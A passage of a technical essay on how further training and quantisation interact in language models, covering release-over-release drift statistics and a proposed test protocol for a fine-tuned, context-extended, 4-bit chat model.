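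The preference that came from explicit text was much more stable. This could mean that quantisation mainly disturbs traits a model acquires indirectly. But the models trained on explicit text had stopped after 9 updates instead of 342, so their weights had changed less, which could also explain the stability. Masud and Shefa cannot separate the two explanations. The study covers only one harmless trait in one model, but it shows that quantisation can greatly change a trait while leaving a control untouched. This is a good reason to repeat tests of refusal and bias on the final build.

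Fine-tuning may also change which weights most need protection. *QuantLRM* (2026) uses the traces of fine-tuning to choose these weights when rounding reasoning models to 3 bits. Its average scores were up to 3.03% higher than those of other methods for models with supervised fine-tuning, and up to 6.55% higher for models with preference training or reinforcement learning. Anyone quantising a fine-tuned model should therefore recompute any calibration on that model instead of reusing the base model's settings.

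### Longer contexts and new languages

Developers extend a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, by training it further on long documents, usually after adjusting how it represents each token's position. They add a language by training the model further on text in that language. Both forms of continued training could affect the model's existing abilities and how well it withstands quantisation.

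Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each of its later training stages. The damage from quantisation fell after context extension, rose considerably after a stage that taught general reasoning, and fell again through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The released model, a weighted average of two earlier copies, was damaged less than either copy. These results are a reason to test quantisation after every stage. They do not show that context extension generally makes models more robust, because they come from one model with one order of stages, and each stage changed both the data and the training settings.

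After extending a model, developers should test its old abilities separately, on short inputs as well as long ones. A model could improve at reading contracts but get worse at answering one-line questions. After adding a language, developers should also retest the old languages, including refusals in them, since Hawkins and colleagues found that harmless training in one language could change compliance in another.

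Perplexity is unreliable for evaluating both kinds of extension because the average can hide damage to long-range reading, just as it hides damage to rare words. If 20 tokens in a 32,000-token document depend on something far back in the text, such as a name defined on the first page, and the loss on each rises by 3 nats, perplexity rises by only 0.2%.

Perplexity can rise even when a model gets better at predicting text in a new language. This can happen when developers add tokens to the vocabulary so that text in that language takes fewer of them. Suppose a 300-byte passage took 100 tokens before the change, with an average loss of 1.5 nats, and takes 60 tokens afterwards, with an average loss of 2.3. The total loss on the passage falls from 150 to 138 nats, so the model predicts the text better, but perplexity rises from 4.5 to 10.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead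 of tokens avoids the problem.

### Small losses over many releases

Losses can also build up across releases. Suppose a company allows each new version to score at most 2 points below the last one. This 2-point limit is an equivalence margin, the largest loss that the company has decided in advance to count as no degradation.

| Release | Accuracy | Loss from previous release | Loss from original |
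|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0 | | |
| 1 | 78.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 77.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 75.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 74.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 72.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Every release passes, yet together they lose 7.5 points. A comparison with the original would have raised the alarm at the second release.

Small tests make this kind of drift hard to see. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to comparisons of a model with its quantised version on the same questions:

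smallest reliably detectable difference = 2.8 × √(flip rate / number of questions)

The factor 2.8 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If 10% of answers flip, a test of 100 questions can reliably detect a difference of 8.9 points, and a test of 500 questions a difference of 4.0. With 500 questions per release, a team would find any one of the 1.5-point losses above significant only about one time in five. The 10% flip rate is an assumption. Zhuang and colleagues couldn't measure it because they had not kept the individual answers from their tests.

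A stricter rule requires evidence that the true loss is below 2 points, instead of accepting any observed loss below 2. With 1,960 questions and a flip rate of 10%, a release with a true loss of 1.5 points would pass the loose rule about three times in four and the strict rule only about one time in ten. The strict rule slows the drift but does not stop it, because releases that lose half a point would still pass fairly often.

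Comparing each release with both the previous version and the original solves most of the problem. The first comparison helps to find the change responsible, and the second shows the total change. However, both can miss a gradual decline from an earlier peak. If the first release raises accuracy from 80% to 86% and the next four lose 1.5 points each, the fifth is back at 80% and passes both comparisons, although it is 6 points below the best release. Comparing each release with the best one so far would reveal this, but the company would need to keep the old weights so that it can run them again in the current test set-up.

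### A proposed protocol for four changes

The following protocol is a proposal based on the evidence, not an established method. Suppose a company downloads a chat model, fine-tunes it on customer support, extends its context, quantises it to 4 bits and puts it on its servers.

Fine-tuning and context extension both come before quantisation, because later training would change the weights, which would then have to be quantised again. If the company also prunes the model, the studies of compression order support doing so before quantisation. They do not settle which of the two training stages should come first. SmolLM3's developers extended the context first, but a company with enough computing power could try both orders.

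The company saves a copy of the model after every stage and also quantises two earlier copies with the same method as controls. The scores below are invented and cover the skills the model had at the start.

| Copy | Accuracy | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | Fixed reference |
| Fine-tuned | 79.0% | Forgetting from fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned and extended | 78.0% | Forgetting from extension |
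| Fine-tuned, extended and quantised | 72.0% | Damage from quantisation |
| The same build on the company's servers | 71.5% | Damage from the serving stack |
| Control: original, quantised | 79.0% | Ordinary cost of quantisation |
| Control: fine-tuned, quantised | 77.5% | Whether fine-tuning raised that cost |

Quantisation lowers the original model's score by 1 point, the fine-tuned copy's by 1.5 and the extended copy's by 6. The interaction is the difference between 6 and 1, or 5 points, and 4.5 of those appear only after the context extension. The company should revise that stage or quantise to more bits, rather than look for a fault in the fine-tuning. Without the controls, it would know only that the 4-bit model performed badly.

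A third control would extend the original without fine-tuning it first, to show whether fine-tuning and extension interact. This control and a repeat of the fine-tuning with a different random seed each require another training run. The repeat is probably the better use of a small budget, since Sheikh found large differences between training runs. If the company expects to train the model again later, it should also stress-test a copy with further training.

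Every copy answers the same questions with the same prompt template. On MMLU, Zhuang and colleagues found that changing only the template moved accuracy by 2 to 10 points, while quantisation moved it by at most 3.2. They used 50 questions per template, so the range is rough, but differences that large can hide the effect of quantisation. The company also saves every answer to count flips and see what the model has lost.

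| Test after each stage | Number of items | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Old knowledge and skills, with written answers | 4,000 | 2 points from the previous copy, 3 from the original |
| Customer support questions, after fine-tuning | 2,000 | 2 points from the fine-tuned copy |
| Refusing harmful requests | 1,000 | 3 points from the original |
| Answering harmless requests | 1,000 | 3 points from the original |
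| Long documents, after extension | 500 | 6 points from the extended copy |
| Tasks with several tool calls | 500 | 6 points from the original |

The item numbers come from the formula above, assuming that 20% of answers flip on old skills, long documents and tool tasks, and 10% on the other tests. With 4,000 questions, the company could also detect an interaction of about 2 points if quantisation flips 10% of the answers in each of the two models and the flips are unrelated. The margins for long documents and tool use are wide because those tests are expensive, not because a loss of 6 points is harmless.

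Perplexity and total variation on a few fixed texts can serve as quick checks before the full tests, but they cannot replace them. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) found that several 5-bit builds of Llama-3.1-8B had the same perplexity (7.43) but markedly different scores on GSM8K and IFEval. The company should also record answer length, because quantisation can lengthen reasoning without changing its accuracy. Once the model is on the servers, the company should check the chat template, tool-call format and settings alongside the tests in the table.

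If the company applies the strict rule above, which requires evidence that the true loss is below the limit, even an unharmed model will often fail at least one of the six tests. If such a model has an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it will pass all six only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). A narrow failure should therefore lead to a second test with new questions, while a large or repeated failure should stop the release.

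None of the studies above ran this whole sequence. The comparison with quantised controls has the best support, because Masud and Shefa used the same design, but they tested only one trait in one model. The margins are judgements about what users would tolerate, and the flip rates after training are guesses that the company should replace with its own figures after the first run. An interaction on test questions has also not been shown to predict what customers will notice. The company could check this by giving a small share of its users the 16-bit version for a few weeks and comparing the results with those of the quantised model.
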